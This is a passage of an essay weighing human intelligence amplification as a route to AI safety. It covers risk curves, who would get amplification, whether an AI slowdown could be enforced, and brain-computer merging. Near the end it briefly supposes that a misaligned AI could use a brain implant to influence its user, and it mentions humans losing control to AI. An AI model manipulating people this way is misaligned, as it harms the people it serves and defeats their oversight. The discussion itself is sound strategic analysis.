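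Dai thought the risk of building an unsafe AI by accident first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because people of limited ability cannot build one and people of very great ability know how to avoid it. If the risk is still rising at our current level of intelligence, raising everyone by ten IQ points might make things worse, even if raising them by 100 would make things much better. Ordinary embryo selection could achieve something closer to ten points than to 100.

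The behaviour of the most intelligent people alive today is not very encouraging either. A commenter on TsviBT's essay, assuming his own IQ was 145, estimated that 11 million people were more intelligent than he was and observed that almost none of them were trying to reduce the danger from AI. After someone objected to his figures, new estimates ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million, but the observation still holds. Highly intelligent people might have good reasons for ignoring the danger, including a reasonable belief that it is small, but their behaviour suggests that intelligence alone does not lead people to work on the problem.

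TsviBT illustrated a similar worry with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The *FAQ* answers partly that if many people use the technology, some should happen to have wisdom and persistence as well as exceptional intelligence. If one amplified person in a hundred had this combination, 10,000 births would produce about a hundred such people. But the other 9,900 would also be exceptionally intelligent, and many might work on AI.

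### Who would get it

Giving amplification only to safety researchers would solve much of this problem, because other AI research would not benefit directly. But it would also create the sinister elite that Vinge warned about, and its members would have to keep the method secret for decades. The idea is even less practical if amplification has to be done at the embryo stage, since nobody can know then who will become a safety researcher.

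TsviBT assumed open access because he thought restricting it was probably infeasible and morally very fraught. He wanted to know whether the plan would still reduce the danger if everyone could take part. Fairness conflicts with safety here because fairer access would help AI research more, though it would also help everything else, including the public's ability to regulate that research.

Even with open access, some people would probably get amplification before others. TsviBT worried that a large first group might form a close community, stop checking one another's mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them with AI. He also thought the first users might tend to ignore reasons for caution. Their children could inherit that attitude or grow up under pressure to serve their parents' ambitions. He listed the children's lack of consent as another drawback of the method.

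Some critics doubt that very intelligent people would be safe. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, considered plans that could produce people with IQs of 300 or higher, and called such people "effectively a successor species". Yudkowsky and Soares argued that augmented humans would not pose a major alignment problem, because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. The two sides are partly discussing different people. An IQ of 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above average, almost twice as far as TsviBT wanted to go. His strongest warning about distorted values was about emulated brains, because their makers would have to fill in missing details by trial and error.

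Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is also less reassuring if ordinary emotions are part of the danger, as Vinge believed. Some people distrust a machine partly because nobody can inspect its motives. They cannot inspect an amplified person's motives either, so they can rely only on that person's resemblance to people they already know.

### Whether the slowdown would hold

The slowdown in AI has to last until the children have grown up and solved the problem. If it had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 47 per cent chance of lasting 25 years. Ten more years for the research would reduce that to 34 per cent.

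TsviBT distinguished "red" AI research, which applies enormous resources to ideas that already work, from "blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Red research needs data centres, which inspectors can detect by their energy use, heat and chips. This partly answers Vinge, who never asked whether inspections could enforce a ban. But blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation, and TsviBT doubted that anyone could stop it.

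Blue research is also what amplified people would speed up most, because it depends on difficult ideas. The slowdown would therefore be hardest to maintain when the new researchers arrived. One good idea could greatly reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI, which could then be built in places the inspectors weren't watching.

TsviBT hoped that amplification might weaken the motive to build AI. If millions of brilliant people were curing diseases and inventing things, there would be less reason to take a dangerous gamble for the same benefits. The *FAQ* concedes that the effect would probably not be very large, because many developers want money, power or status. An AI may also cost less than a brilliant person, and a company can copy it.

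Even if amplified people worked out how to make AI safe, ordinary people might be unable to check the solution. In *The Problem*, MIRI argued against building superhuman AI at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. If only amplified people understood the solution, that consensus would have to come from them. Everyone else would have to decide whether to trust an answer they could not follow, just as they would if they were checking the work of a machine more capable than they are.

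A slowdown needs a purpose, however. The *FAQ* compares a pause without a long-term plan to bailing out a boat without mending the hull. This is a good reason to start work on amplification early, even if nobody can guarantee a pause, but it applies equally to any other plan that might remove the danger for good.

### Merging with machines

People who expect no slowdown have a different reason to want amplification. In *We have to Upgrade*, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb (2023) estimated that AGI was three or four years away and that humans would lose control two or three years after that. He called work on brain-computer interfaces "one of the most underrepresented ways to work on AI safety". The idea of merging is that people connected directly to computers would gain abilities as the machines did. This is much closer to Vinge's hope of keeping up with events than the amplify-first plan is.

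Present implants are a long way from this. TsviBT noted that they provided fewer than 10,000 connections and thought a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. Existing electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. The contributor to lukemarks's discussion roughly guessed that Neuralink's implants had about 100,000 times less bandwidth than the connection between the two halves of a brain.

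Going from 10,000 connections to a million takes two tenfold increases, and closing a 100,000-fold gap takes five. If each increase took three years, they would take 6 and 15 years respectively. McCaleb's March 2023 estimates implied about six more years of human control in total. The merger would therefore come too late by his own estimates unless the engineering went unusually fast or AI progressed more slowly than he expected.

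More connections alone would not be enough. TsviBT pointed out that programmers do not know how a computer should use signals from a brain to help that brain think. He was more hopeful about linking brains to each other, since neurons already work with one another. But he was unsure that two linked people would be much better at hard philosophical problems.

Merging with an AI also would not make it safe. A faster connection would bring the AI's answers to a person sooner, but she would still have to check them. If the AI's aims were bad, the implant would give it a more direct way to influence her. People would therefore have to know how to make the AI safe before they could safely merge with it, and supporters of amplifying people first propose that plan because they think nobody alive knows how.
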